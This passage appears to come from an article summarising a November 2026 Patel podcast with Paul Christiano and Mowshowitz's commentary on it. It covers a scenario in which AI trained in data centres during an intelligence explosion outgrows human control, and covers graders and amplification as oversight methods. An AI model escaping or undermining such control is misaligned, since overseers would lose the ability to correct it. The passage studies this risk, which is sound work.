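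In the interview, he discusses how AI systems would be trained during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could develop abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. If he is right, overseers could not count on having years to watch such a system work in the outside world before its abilities became dangerous.

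Christiano still expects better graders to help for a while, and hopes that AI systems will then find a more lasting solution. Patel's summary of this plan does not mention iterated amplification. Better graders could split up the work of judging, so the omission doesn't show that Christiano has rejected the idea.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, writes that the world Christiano describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016, except for the timing. The timing matters a great deal for decomposition because Ought's experiments with people took more than a year and left the main question open, and Christiano now thinks the most dangerous period could begin within months. His remaining hope also depends on a task that amplification was meant to help with, judging whether any method AI systems propose for controlling superintelligence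 works before relying on it.
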